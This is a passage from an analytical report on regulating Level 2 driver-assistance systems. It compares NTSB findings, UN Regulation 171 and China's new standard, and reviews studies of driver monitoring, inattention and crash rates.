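- monitor both where the driver is looking and whether their hands are ready to steer;
- give at least two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a vibration, within ten seconds, and add a third kind or start slowing the car within 20;
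- slow the car if the driver still doesn't respond, call for help and stay off for the rest of the trip;
- change lanes only when the driver starts or confirms the move;
- wait for the driver before moving off after a long stop;
- let the driver steer without switching the lane-centring off;
- refuse to work if the driver is unbelted or has turned off emergency braking or lane-departure protection.

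None of the 14 systems earned a "good" rating. Lexus's Teammate was "acceptable", GM's Super Cruise and one version of Nissan's ProPILOT were "marginal", and the other 11 were "poor", including Autopilot, Full Self-Driving and BlueCruise.

The criteria show that a private body could write a usable test for driver monitoring, but also that a system's rating depends heavily on what the test measures. Ford's systems came closest to meeting the monitoring requirements because they reacted quickly when a driver's face turned away or something blocked the camera. The two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, both in the three weeks before the ratings came out, involved behaviour that is harder to detect.

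### The BlueCruise investigation

In the San Antonio crash, the driver's brief glances at the road had kept resetting the distraction timer. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, probably by the navigation system, and it attributed that distraction to overreliance on driver assistance. The crash also happened partly because the car could not detect the stationary Honda and because the Honda was stopped in a live lane, possibly because its driver was drunk.

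In Philadelphia, the Ford's driver was going 72 mph through a work zone with a 45 mph limit at 3:15 a.m. The NTSB blamed her failure to respond on alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and on distraction, probably by her phone. Ford's camera could miss that kind of distraction. BlueCruise also allowed hands-free driving in the work zone, and drivers could set its speed control up to 20 mph over the limit. The NTSB found that at 45 mph, the car would have been more likely to warn her sooner or make the crash less severe.

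Better monitoring might have helped the sober driver in San Antonio more than the impaired driver in Philadelphia, who could have ignored or misjudged a warning. For impaired drivers, the NTSB repeated its call for the alcohol-detection technology that section 24220 requires.

Of the six new recommendations in March 2026, three went to NHTSA, two to Ford and one to the Department of Transportation, which the NTSB wants to issue guidelines for Level 2 systems. Besides automatic crash notices to makers, NHTSA should require new Level 2 cars to record what the automation, the alerts and the monitoring were doing. It should also require driver monitoring that can:

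- warn about short glances away that add up over a longer period;
- tell a look at the road from a look at a phone in the same direction;
- give alerts of more than one kind, early enough to keep the driver's eyes off the road as briefly as possible.

This last recommendation replaces H-20-3 and H-20-4. The NTSB closed both as "Acceptable Response", although NHTSA had produced no standard in six years. The NTSB had first asked for data recording after the Williston crash, and it marked its new request "Unacceptable Response" on the day it made it. It closed its parallel recommendation to SAE International because SAE had not replied.

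The new monitoring recommendation describes what systems should be able to do but gives no thresholds. NHTSA would still have to decide how many short glances over how many seconds should trigger a warning, and how to test whether a camera can recognise a phone. The NTSB noted that NHTSA was researching repeatable procedures for this purpose.

The NTSB also noted that a recent federal standard for emergency braking covers crashes like these two. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announces a move to delay that standard. If the delay goes ahead, American drivers will wait longer for this automatic braking as well as for better monitoring.

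### Driverless cars and federal policy in 2026

In 2026, much of the federal work on vehicle automation concerned cars with no driver to monitor. In June, the Department of Transportation proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for vehicles built only for automated driving (Popa, *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). In July, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said the agency would "absolutely" consider ending the steering-wheel requirement for driverless cars, though this was a statement of intent rather than a proposed rule (Claims Journal, *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels*, 2026). The administration was also working on requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026).

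Tesla began commercial service with its Cybercab in Austin, Texas, on 3 September, without waiting for a new steering-wheel rule. The car has no fixed steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla self-certified that it met every applicable standard. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), dated the same day, opens an audit of that certification, including whether Tesla had treated some standards as inapplicable.

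The American plan to drop the steering-wheel rule and the EU's new policy on driver cameras deal with different cars, although Popa (2026), in *US may scrap the steering-wheel rule for driverless cars*, presents them as opposite answers to one question. A steering wheel is no safeguard in a car whose passengers are not expected to drive, so a country could drop the rule for those cars and still require cameras wherever a person must supervise. The United States has so far moved only on the rules for driverless cars.

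Crashes involving supervised systems have continued. In September NHTSA opened an investigation into openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software, after five collisions with stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). In November Hill and Parkinson reported three more fatal crashes in which federal records listed a Tesla system as engaged (2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*). Redactions in those records limit what outsiders can learn about the causes.

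### Did NHTSA wait too long?

The case against waiting is that people kept dying in the kind of crash the NTSB had described in 2017. Drivers looked away for long periods and missed visible hazards, while the cars treated a hand on the wheel as proof of attention. Camera-based monitoring was on sale by 2018, so NHTSA could not claim that the technology was unavailable.

The argument against an early federal standard is that one written straight after Williston would probably have measured whether drivers had their hands on the wheel. Most carmakers already did this by sensing torque on the steering wheel. The closest model was a UN rule for lane-keeping systems, then due to take effect in 2018, that required a warning after 15 seconds of hands-off driving and a controlled switch-off after a minute. Such a rule would have cut short the Williston driver's six-minute stretches of hands-off driving.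 But it could also have barred Super Cruise, which let drivers take their hands off the wheel because it monitored them with a camera. American carmakers would then have had less reason to develop camera monitoring, which is the better measure, and NHTSA might not have corrected the standard soon, since it is slow to amend its rules.

That argument is persuasive for 2017 but weakens with each later year. By 2020 the NTSB was asking for a performance standard, which could have been written without mentioning the steering wheel. By July 2023 the European Commission had adopted a test for long looks away from the road, and American regulators could have adapted it. Carmakers were installing driver cameras by choice, so public acceptance was less of an obstacle than it had been for the seat-belt interlock. By the timing test, a US rule against long glances away from the road has been overdue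 since about mid-2023.

The number of deaths the delay caused is much harder to estimate. A standard applies to new cars and needs lead time, so even one issued in 2021 would have covered few of the cars in NHTSA's 13 fatal frontal crashes. A standard would not necessarily have prevented the BlueCruise deaths either. Both Fords already had a camera, and a rule modelled on the EU's first test could have allowed the same lapses.

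NHTSA has less excuse for the delay in gathering data. It could have required crash reports, mileage data and records of what the automation was doing without having a valid measure of attention, and none of these requirements would have tied manufacturers to torque sensing. NHTSA did not order crash reporting until five years after the Williston crash, and it still does not require manufacturers to report mileage or record what the automation was doing.

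## The UN and Chinese rules for driver assistance since 2022

While NHTSA was still studying driver monitoring, WP.29 wrote a binding regulation, UN Regulation 171, for the kind of Level 2 system involved in the Tesla and Ford crashes. It entered into force on 22 September 2024. The regulation limits how long a driver may look away or let go of the wheel, and requires makers to report the mileage figures that NHTSA still doesn't collect. WP.29 left some paragraphs blank for features it was not yet ready to allow, and began to fill them within six months. China followed the UN work closely and has written its own mandatory standard, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

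### From separate features to a general rule

Regulation 79, the UN's rule for steering equipment, requires the 15-second hands-off warning for lane-keeping systems. It sets separate requirements for each feature, such as keeping the car in its lane or changing lane at the driver's command. If a manufacturer builds a feature the regulation does not cover, such as automatic steering round a roundabout, the authority has no requirements to test it against and normally cannot approve it. By the early 2020s, manufacturers were developing such features faster than WP.29 could write a section for each.

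WP.29 therefore wrote a rule that covers any Level 2 system. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) describes the rule as "filling an existing regulatory gap". The rule sets general requirements and adds conditions for lane changes, turns, roundabouts and steering round obstacles. The maker must declare what its system does, the conditions it works in and how the car responds at the limits of those conditions. The authority audits this evidence and tests the car on a track and on public roads. The maker must also keep monitoring its cars after sale. Regulation 79 remains in force, and makers can still use it for simpler steering functions.

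General requirements are harder to test, so WP.29 used three strengths of wording:

- **"Shall"** marks a requirement the car must always meet. For example, the system must be off each time the driver starts the car.
- **"Shall aim to"** allows for circumstances that defeat the system. The car must aim to detect when it has reached the limits of what it can handle.
- **"Shall be designed to"** applies where the authority can judge the design more easily than the result.

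The rules use the "designed to" wording for the central duty, which is to keep the driver engaged. An authority can time the warnings meant to maintain that engagement, but not the engagement itself.

### The warning sequence

A Level 2 car approved under Regulation 171 must monitor the driver's hands and gaze, and may use head position when it cannot detect the eyes. Looking at the dashboard or instrument panel counts as looking away. The table gives the latest times the regulation's original version permits above 10 km/h, counted from when the driver looks away or lets go of the wheel.

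| Step | Eyes away | Hands off | Hands off, eyes on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | 5 s | 5 s | 10 s |
| Stronger warning | 8 s | 15 s | 20 s |
| Order to take control | 13 s | not required | not required |
| Automatic stop begins | 18 s | 25 s | 30 s |

Suppose a driver at 130 km/h starts reading a message and ignores every warning. If the car uses all the time the rules allow, it travels about 180 metres before giving the first warning, which is normally a visual signal with a sound or vibration. It gives a stronger warning at 290 metres. At 470 metres it signals that the driver must take over the steering, or both steering and speed. It begins to stop after 650 metres.

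Drivers get more time to return their hands to the wheel than their eyes to the road. If the camera confirms that the driver is watching the road, the carmaker may delay the first hands-on warning, which can be silent, by five seconds. This delays the later steps too. A driver who never takes the wheel could travel 900 metres before the car begins to stop, or nearly 1.1 kilometres with the delay. The extra time is reasonable because someone watching the road with their hands in their lap can usually respond sooner than someone holding the wheel and reading.

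All these figures are upper limits, so a carmaker may warn earlier or go directly to a stronger alert. The ten-second rule for Level 3 cars is instead a minimum, which keeps the driver from being rushed.

The five-second limit on looking away from the road is harder to defend. Under the EU's distraction rule, a person steering by hand at 50 km/h or more gets a warning within 3.5 seconds of looking down. A person whose car is steering may wait 1.5 seconds longer for a warning, although automation makes inattention more likely. The car does stay in its lane in the meantime, and Regulation 171 also covers sideways glances that the EU rule does not. But if the car fails to detect a stopped vehicle, the driver needs to look up just as soon as someone steering by hand.

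### Short glances and repeat offenders

Under Regulation 171, a driver who looks back at the road counts as attentive again after a "sufficient duration", which the maker sets at 0.2 seconds or more. Ford's system in San Antonio used settings of five seconds and 0.2 seconds, which would have met the regulation's fixed limits.

The regulation also requires makers to have a strategy for drivers who repeatedly look away for short periods, which might have helped. The system could, for example, require a longer look at the road or warn the driver at once. WP.29 did not specify a number of glances or a time period, so the protection depends on what the maker proposes and the authority accepts. This is still better than the EU's first distraction test, which left repeated glances to a later stage.

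The lockout for drivers who keep ignoring warnings is weak. Makers must lock such drivers out of the system until the next engine start, but the only fixed trigger is more than one automatic stop. A driver could let the warning sequence run for 17 seconds, look up, and repeat this for the whole trip without reaching that trigger. An authority may ask for something stricter, since makers must also have measures against long periods of poor engagement.

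WP.29 was more precise about speed, which mattered in the Philadelphia crash. Its rules do not let drivers set the car to exceed every speed limit by a fixed margin, a setting BlueCruise allowed. When the car detects a lower limit, it must normally reduce its maximum speed to match, although the maker may let the driver reject the change. Under these rules, a car that recognised the 45 mph limit in the Philadelphia work zone would at least have proposed slowing down.

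### What WP.29 left for later

In the original version, the driver had to start each manoeuvre or confirm the car's proposal. Two paragraphs contained only the words "Reserved for hands-off requirements", and others were reserved for manoeuvres that the car starts by itself, such as overtaking a lorry without the driver's confirmation. WP.29 had already settled a few conditions for these manoeuvres, including that the driver must not be disengaged and should get at least three seconds' notice where possible.

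Reserved paragraphs, which are left blank for later rules, let regulators approve the uses they agree on before they settle the rest. They also show manufacturers what the rules are likely to cover next, and keep the paragraph numbers stable when new text is added. But people expect a blank paragraph to be filled eventually, so delegates who would rather leave it blank have to explain why.

WP.29 postponed common warning signals too. It wanted a uniform standard, perhaps from the International Organization for Standardization, for the displays, messages and controls of Level 2 cars, so that drivers could switch between makes without relearning them. The regulation gives an example of a hands-on symbol and requires clear messages, but carmakers design most of the signals themselves. Carmakers must publish free instructions, though WP.29 accepts that neither the regulation nor an authority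 can guarantee that drivers read or understand them.

The most serious omission is a direct test of whether the driver is mentally engaged. WP.29 says in the introduction that monitoring is "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement", meaning that a driver may be looking at the road and thinking about something else. Manufacturers must check for other signs, such as drowsiness, when a driver has given no input for a long time. Delegates could allow hands-off driving as soon as they agreed on its conditions, but they cannot require a direct test for cognitive disengagement until one exists.

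### Crash notices and yearly reports

Regulation 171 requires makers to notify the approval authority of serious crashes "as soon as practical" after learning of them. A crash counts if the system was on at the time or within the previous five seconds, and either someone needed medical help or an airbag or similar device fired. The first notice can be brief, but the maker must then investigate whether the system contributed. If it probably did, the maker must tell the authority about any planned design changes. If a remedy is needed, the authority informs its counterparts in other countries.

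At least once a year, makers must also report:

- known serious crashes;
- the number of cars with the system, and the distance they covered with it active and on standby;
- automatic stops after a driver failed to respond;
- occasions when the system switched itself off, sorted by cause;
- the share of the distance driven at a set speed above the detected limit.

The distance figures are a clear improvement on NHTSA's reporting order because they let an authority calculate crashes per million kilometres and see whether the rate changes after a software update. The authority still has to account for people using these systems mostly on easier roads.

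In other respects the American order is stronger. Its window before the crash is 30 seconds, compared with five in the UN rule, and it sets a reporting deadline in days. The UN reports also omit the number of attention warnings, so an authority will learn how often cars had to stop because the driver was unresponsive, but not how often drivers needed a reminder. The UN rule does not require publication, so outside researchers may see none of this evidence.

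Approval authorities in different countries hold the reports, which makes patterns harder to spot. A later supplement gives them guidance on exchanging crash information through DETA, a shared online database. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 1 to the 01 series of amendments* (2025) records that the supplement passed by 41 votes to none.

The reports may also stop too soon. In May 2026 Germany pointed out that the duty to report yearly lasts only until production ends, and asked what legal basis UN rules have for imposing obligations after that. Cars stay on the road for many years after a model is discontinued, and their software and sensors can still fail.

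### Filling the blank paragraphs

WP.29 first expanded the regulation in March 2025 with the 01 series of amendments. No country objected within the six months allowed, so the series became binding on 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025). A new series creates a new version of a regulation, while a supplement adjusts an existing one.

| Version | WP.29 vote | In force | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
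| Original | March 2024 | September 2024 | Hands on the wheel; driver starts or confirms each manoeuvre |
| 01 series | March 2025 | September 2025 | Hands-off driving and car-initiated manoeuvres on motorways |
| 02 series | June 2026 | Expected early 2027 | Car-initiated manoeuvres on other roads, and on motorways with hands off |

GRVA, the working party that drafts these rules, endorsed the 02 series in January 2026. WP.29's administrative committee adopted it in June at the same session as the new regulation for self-driving cars, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*. The expected date in the table is based on the usual six-month objection period.

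At the January meeting, China's representative asked why the regulation was changing so often and whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. He also asked whether anyone had done evaluations or surveys before adopting the changes. Norway raised a similar question. The exchange appears in the meeting report excerpts in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026).

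The chair of the drafting task force, a Russian official, replied that the work proceeded in phases. He said each new series added uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies in the previous version. GRVA's chair added that any regulation was expected to improve safety, and invited all delegations to send data.

That reply explains the speed of the amendments but doesn't answer the question. New uses rely on the monitoring already in the regulation. When drivers may take their hands off the wheel, the car depends more on its camera to monitor them, so evidence about how well cameras work matters more.

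The yearly reports could hardly have supplied that evidence in time. A maker that obtained approval on the first possible day would not have had to submit a yearly report until September 2025. WP.29 had voted for the 01 series six months earlier, and GRVA endorsed the 02 series only four months later. Delegates could have used crash notices or experience from the United States. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 171* shows that the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom asked in January 2025 for experience from deployed systems.

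Norway also objected to the content of the 02 series. It welcomed better driver monitoring, but warned that combining hands-off driving with car-initiated manoeuvres could bring Level 2 too close to automated driving. A person in such a car may sit with their hands in their lap while it overtakes, much as in a Level 3 car, but must still notice every hazard the system misses.

### The campaigners' objection

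The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) made the same argument more forcefully a few days after the meeting, in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). Its automation specialist, Frank Mütze, said that asking people to monitor a complex machine for long periods and then intervene in a split second was "a recipe for disaster". ETSC argued that a driver who is looking at the road may not be ready to act, as WP.29 had acknowledged in the original regulation. It also objected that the driver would remain fully responsible for manoeuvres the car initiated.

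ETSC complained that Europe was "driving blind" because no central agency monitors these crashes, and called for an EU road safety agency to investigate them independently. "Driving blind" overstates the problem, since Regulation 171 already requires crash notices and mileage reports. But ETSC is right that scattered reports are a poor substitute for an investigator like the NTSB, whose San Antonio investigation found a fault that yearly totals would not have shown.

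The closest thing to a reply is what the two chairs had told China and Norway. Supporters of the amendments can also point to the stricter monitoring in the 02 series, and to the hands-off systems that Americans already use without any federal standard. Blocking such systems in Europe would protect drivers from their risks but leave European authorities with no experience of them. WP.29 could have addressed both concerns by moving more slowly. It could have allowed hands-off driving on motorways first, collected two or three years of reports, and then decided about other roads.

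### The November proposals

In May 2026 GRVA sent two more supplements to WP.29 for a vote in November. One amends the original version and adds a paragraph to the introduction saying that the regulation reflects current technology and needs continuous review based on data. That would partly address China's and Norway's complaint, although an introduction cannot require manufacturers to supply more data.

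The other supplement, for the 01 series, was more contentious. As first proposed, it would have allowed hands-off driving at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like roads", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement [2] to the 01 series of amendments* (2026). The carmakers' international association suggested defining these as roads with at least two lanes, a speed limit of 80 km/h or more, a barrier between the two directions and no level junctions or marked crossings. Pedestrians and cyclists could legally use these roads, unlike motorways.

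China's expert said the category did not fit his country's road classification, and Norway's expert asked what safety benefit it would bring. France's expert said it was meant only for the 02 series. GRVA amended the draft before sending it on. The GlobalAutoRegs (2026) entries for both supplements predate the November vote and do not include its result.

The task force has paused its work until it receives concrete proposals, and has asked people who apply the regulation for feedback. Authorities could use the pause to compare reports from cars approved under the original version with those from cars approved under the 01 series. If they do, the next extension could be based on the evidence that China and Norway asked for.

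### The Xiaomi crash and China's response

China attends WP.29 but has not joined the 1958 Agreement, so it does not apply Regulation 171. On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, and three people died. Xiaomi said the car had been travelling at 116 km/h with its driver assistance on, and the system warned of an obstacle and began to slow the car only seconds before the impact.

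Chinese regulators were working on driver assistance before the crash drew public attention to it. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology began preparing a mandatory standard in 2024. In February 2025, the ministry and the market regulator issued a notice tightening control of approvals, recalls and software updates for cars with these systems, as the law firm CMS describes in *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission*.

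On 16 April 2025 the ministry met nearly 60 company representatives and told them not to exaggerate what their systems could do and to inform buyers properly. Makers quickly changed their wording. Xiaomi replaced "smart driving" with "assisted driving" in a product name, and Tesla dropped the label FSD, short for Full Self-Driving, from its Chinese website. These examples come from *脱手五秒就报警* by the motoring commentator Che Degang (车德钢, 2026). Regulation 171 also forbids makers to mislead customers about what a system can do, but the Chinese ministry acted before its own standard was ready.

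By June 2025 the ministry had formally proposed new safety rules, and S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *China proposes new safety rules amid ADAS-related incidents involving Xiaomi* linked the proposal to Xiaomi's crashes. The crashes did not start the process, though they may have added urgency. A first draft was open for comment from 17 September to 15 November 2025, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. Internet Info Agency's *Draft Mandatory National Standard for Level 2 ADAS Released* (2026) reported that a revised draft in April 2026 was open for comment for only one week.

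Chinese authorities approved the final standard, GB 47955-2026, on 27 June 2026. The Beijing News (新京报) report *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026) includes the ministry's statement. By then, 70 per cent of new passenger cars in China had Level 2 assistance, and more than 30 per cent could follow a navigation route with it.

### What the Chinese standard requires

The standard divides Level 2 systems into three classes. A basic single-lane system may only keep its lane and control its speed. A basic multi-lane system may also change lanes, but only when the driver operates the indicator stalk. A navigation system can overtake, take slip roads and handle junctions by itself, although it may not cross a solid line to change lanes. Wang (王, 2026), in *L2强标落地*, expects the classes to end marketing labels such as "L2.9", which make a system sound more capable than an ordinary Level 2 system.

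The monitoring times closely follow the original Regulation 171. Above 10 km/h, the car must prompt the driver after five seconds with hands off the wheel and give a stronger warning ten seconds later. When the driver looks away, Che lists a warning after five seconds, a stronger one three seconds later and an order to take control five seconds after that. The driver then has ten seconds before the car begins to stop itself. By this sequence, the stop could begin as late as 23 seconds after the driver looks away, compared with 18 under the UN rule. If the ten seconds run from the stronger warning, as in the UN text, both limits are 18 seconds.

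China's lockout is much stricter. One automatic stop, or three stronger warnings within any 30 minutes, disables the assistance for at least 30 minutes. The driver in the earlier example, who looks away for 17 seconds at a time, would lose the assistance after doing so a third time. This rule addresses repeated inattention before it leads to an automatic stop, and WP.29 could adopt it without waiting for better cameras.

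Drivers may still try to defeat the monitoring. If someone covers the camera, the car must stop making automatic lane changes. During the October 2026 holiday, police in several places checked cars at toll stations for weights hung on steering wheels, and a driver caught with one faced a 200-yuan fine and three penalty points. In February, China's highest court published as guidance a case in which a court had convicted a drunk car owner of dangerous driving. He had fitted a device to evade monitoring and fallen asleep in the passenger seat.

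The standard also sets tests for the car itself, including 46 on closed tracks by Che's count. At 80 km/h, the car must detect a stationary obstacle 120 metres ahead and brake smoothly to a stop. That takes gentle, steady braking of about 2.1 m/s². At 120 km/h, a common expressway limit, stopping in the same distance would take 4.6 m/s² even if the car reacted instantly. A pass at 80 km/h is therefore weak evidence that a car could have avoided the Xiaomi crash or the San Antonio one.

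Every car with such a system must carry a recorder that stores what the car, the system and the surrounding traffic were doing. Drivers must read the instructions and complete training before first using the assistance, and regularly confirm that they still understand it (Xu 徐, 2026, *组合驾驶辅助系统有了明确安全规范*). Training is a sensible addition to the UN approach, which relies on people reading published instructions. Asking drivers to reconfirm their understanding on a screen may achieve little, because they can tap a button without reading.

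### Dates, costs and the hands-off question

Press accounts disagree about when makers must comply. Wang reports that new models must meet the standard from 1 January 2027 and models already in production by January 2028. But according to Gasgoo's *Draft for Approval of Mandatory National Standard*, the April draft gave makers 13 months after the standard takes effect for new approvals and 25 months for existing ones. Counted from January 2027, those periods would end in early 2028 and early 2029. In its statement, the ministry confirms only the January 2027 start.

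The difference matters to makers of cheaper cars. Che cites industry estimates that cameras and recorders will add at least several hundred yuan to each car's cost, and suggests that some makers may remove driver assistance from their cheapest models. That would reduce misuse, but only because those cars would no longer have the feature.

Li (2026), in *China mandates safety rules for driver-assist systems as adoption hits 70%*, describes the standard as stricter than international rules. The ministry more cautiously calls its requirements more detailed than Regulation 171's but consistent with them on the core technical points. Both descriptions fit the lockout and the extra tests, but the first warning times are no stricter.

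The largest difference is that China requires drivers to keep holding the wheel, even when a navigation system chooses its own lane changes. WP.29 has relaxed this safeguard, and its 01 and 02 series let drivers take their hands off on motorways. The two approaches will soon be in use on millions of cars. Comparing their crash rates could show whether holding the wheel still adds protection when a camera monitors the driver's eyes. For that comparison, China would have to record how far the cars are driven as well as their crashes, and both sides would have to publish their results.

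## How well monitored drivers supervise automation

On a track near Gothenburg, Volvo tested whether drivers who were watching the road or holding the wheel would step in when the car made a mistake. More than a quarter of them ran into an obstacle they were looking at. The UN and Chinese rules, which came years later, are both based on the assumption that such drivers will step in.

### Eyes on the obstacle

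*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reported three experiments with 106 drivers. In two of them, 76 people each sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 for 30 minutes while it followed another car at up to 70 km/h. A driver in the back seat controlled the car to imitate automation that almost never goes wrong.

*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) describes the set-up and reanalyses the results. The researchers told participants that the system had limits, for example with objects in the lane, and that they had to intervene when needed. Sixty people learned this in a classroom and 16 from written instructions. Anyone who looked away for too long or too often got a reminder.

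After half an hour, the Volvo came over a crest and the driver could see an object in the lane 206 metres ahead, either an inflatable car or a rubbish bag. The lead car soon hid the object again, then swerved when it was about 60 metres, or three seconds, away. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning, and 21 of the 76 drivers (28 per cent) hit the object.

All but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. Yet about a third of those who crashed never put their hands on the wheel, nearly half never steered, and none braked.

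The researchers also required 30 of the drivers to hold the wheel, while the other 46 could let go. Drivers in the first group who took their hands off got a message after five seconds and a sound after ten.

| Drivers who crashed | Inflatable car | Rubbish bag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to hold the wheel | 5 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Could let go | 3 of 15 | 9 of 31 | 12 of 46 (26%) |

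Holding the wheel did not make people steer sooner either. In the experiment that compared two groups of 30, the median driver who had to keep their hands on the wheel began to steer 1.3 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.6 seconds for the median driver who did not.

These groups are too small to rule out an effect from keeping hands on the wheel. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in crash rates runs from 17 percentage points lower with the hands-on requirement to 25 points higher. Pipkorn and colleagues also note that keeping hands on the wheel might help when the car steers wrongly and discourage people from picking up a phone. China's hands-on rule could still be worthwhile for those reasons, but this experiment does not support the idea that a driver holding the wheel is ready to avoid a stopped car.

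### Looking and expecting to act

Afterwards, participants rated how much they had trusted the automation to handle the obstacle. All 21 who crashed were among the 46 with high trust, and none of the 26 with low trust crashed. In an earlier analysis that Pipkorn and colleagues cite, 95 per cent of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act, although the researchers had told them otherwise.

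Pipkorn and colleagues explain the delay by how drivers judge their approach to an object. The object grows in the driver's view as the car gets closer, and someone driving by hand brakes or steers when it grows faster than expected. A driver who expects the car to respond will tolerate more of this growth while waiting. At 70 km/h, the car covers about ten of the last 60 metres in each half-second of waiting. The median high-trust driver began to steer when 1.1 seconds away from the object, compared with 1.9 seconds for the median low-trust driver.

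The trust ratings are weaker evidence than they look, because participants gave them after the event. Someone who has just driven into a rubbish bag while waiting for the car to steer round it has an obvious reason to say they trusted the car. The track also had no other traffic, and participants knew they were in a study. They may have felt safer than on a motorway, though they may also have been more alert.

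Even so, a gaze camera can detect a driver who has not seen a hazard, as in San Antonio, but not one who has seen it and is waiting for the car to respond. The instructions did not solve this problem, which suggests that the training China's standard requires may not either.

Gaze over a longer period may reveal more about crash risk. In *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019) analysed the whole drive for 54 of the participants and linked three habits to crashing: looking at the road too little, staring at it with an unusually fixed gaze, and being slow to look up after a reminder. The first was the most common, found in 70 per cent of those who crashed. A car could measure all three, though 54 people on one track are too few to base a legal limit on. A driver who stares straight ahead would pass both the EU's distraction test and the gaze limits in Regulation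 171.

### How drivers adapt to reminders

Half an hour is too short to show what people do once they know a system well, so IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology filmed drivers for a month. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) followed 14 people who had never used partial automation. Each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 as their own car. Autopilot still monitored attention only by torque on the steering wheel.

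The drivers covered about 12,000 miles on Autopilot and received 3,858 warnings, roughly one every three miles. About half the time, they had at least one hand on the wheel but weren't turning it enough for the sensor to register. Drivers responded too slowly to only 72 warnings, which then escalated. Sixteen of those ended with the car slowing down and locking the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

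IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that between the first and fourth weeks of the month, initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26 per cent, while escalations fell by 64 per cent. Drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road and how to silence the reminder by nudging the steering wheel. In the seconds around each alert, they also spent more time looking away, doing other things and driving with both hands off the wheel. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said that if a system teaches people that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds", they will do that.

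In the yearly reports under Regulation 171, which cover automatic stops but not reminders, this month would have looked like an improvement.

One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. Losing Autopilot for the rest of the trip evidently did little to deter that person, and China's 30-minute lockout may be no more effective with such drivers. The other 13 drivers had only four lockouts between them, so the penalty may have deterred them, or they may never have needed it. Mueller and colleagues examined behaviour only around the alerts, so their results do not show how distracted the drivers were at other times.

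In *Rinse and repeat* (2024), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues studied 29 people from the Boston area who each drove a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's Level 2 system, Pilot Assist, required hands on the wheel. Analysts coded motorway video for phone use, eating, grooming and similar activities. All groups of drivers did these things more often with Pilot Assist than when driving manually.

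Volvo updated the software twice during the study, which divided the drivers into three groups. The 20 people who drove before the second update became more distracted in the second fortnight. The last nine had more urgent warnings, with escalating colours and tones, and were distracted for more than 30 per cent of their time using the system throughout the month.

These results do not show that the stronger warnings backfired. The researchers recruited the last group because its members drove more on motorways, and their training emphasised the system's benefits, while the earlier groups heard more about its limits. All the drivers also chose when to switch Pilot Assist on, and may have preferred easy stretches where they would have picked up a phone anyway.

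### Crash rates with and without partial automation

Distracted drivers need not crash more often if the automation itself prevents enough crashes, for instance by keeping a steady distance from the car ahead. An early bulletin from the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), an affiliate of IIHS, reported that Nissan's ProPILOT Assist was preventing crashes. According to Insurance-Canada.ca (2020), HLDI was more cautious by 2020 because its data covered just under 9,000 insured vehicle-years and the results were not statistically significant.

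Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, ran a better test. She compared Nissan Rogues and BMWs that had partial automation with similar cars that had only automatic emergency braking or lane-departure prevention. Her data were police-reported crashes from 17 states and mileage estimated from odometer readings. She counted crashes in which the car ran into the one ahead or drifted out of its lane, since automation should help prevent these.

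BMWs with partial automation did not have significantly fewer lane-departure crashes. The results for the Nissans in *Convenience or safety system?* look much better at first.

| Nissan Rogues with ProPILOT Assist | Motorways and similar roads | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end crashes | 26% fewer | 43% fewer |
| Lane-departure crashes | 25% fewer | 31% fewer |

Drivers seldom use ProPILOT on slow roads, so it can't explain the larger crash reductions there. Something else about these cars or their owners must have lowered the crash rate, and it probably did so on motorways too. Better headlights are one possible explanation, because cars with ProPILOT generally had them and their advantage in lane-departure crashes on motorways grew to 43 per cent in the dark.

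Cicchino knew which cars had the system but not whether it was on at the time of a crash. If people used it for only a small part of their driving, even a real benefit would be hard to detect. For the BMWs, she left out rear-end crashes because cars with the more advanced packages also had better emergency braking.

Comparing Autopilot's crash rate with that of ordinary driving is more misleading, because it ignores the type of road. In 2021, American interstates accounted for 26 per cent of miles driven but only 10 per cent of crashes. A system that did nothing would therefore appear to cut crashes per mile by about 68 per cent if drivers used it only on interstates.

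Cicchino concluded that there was no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. In June 2026, the head of vehicle research at IIHS told Motor1 that the institute's data still showed no benefit (*The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*). The automation may prevent about as many crashes as distraction causes, or it may have little effect either way, so the lack of a benefit does not show that the systems do harm.

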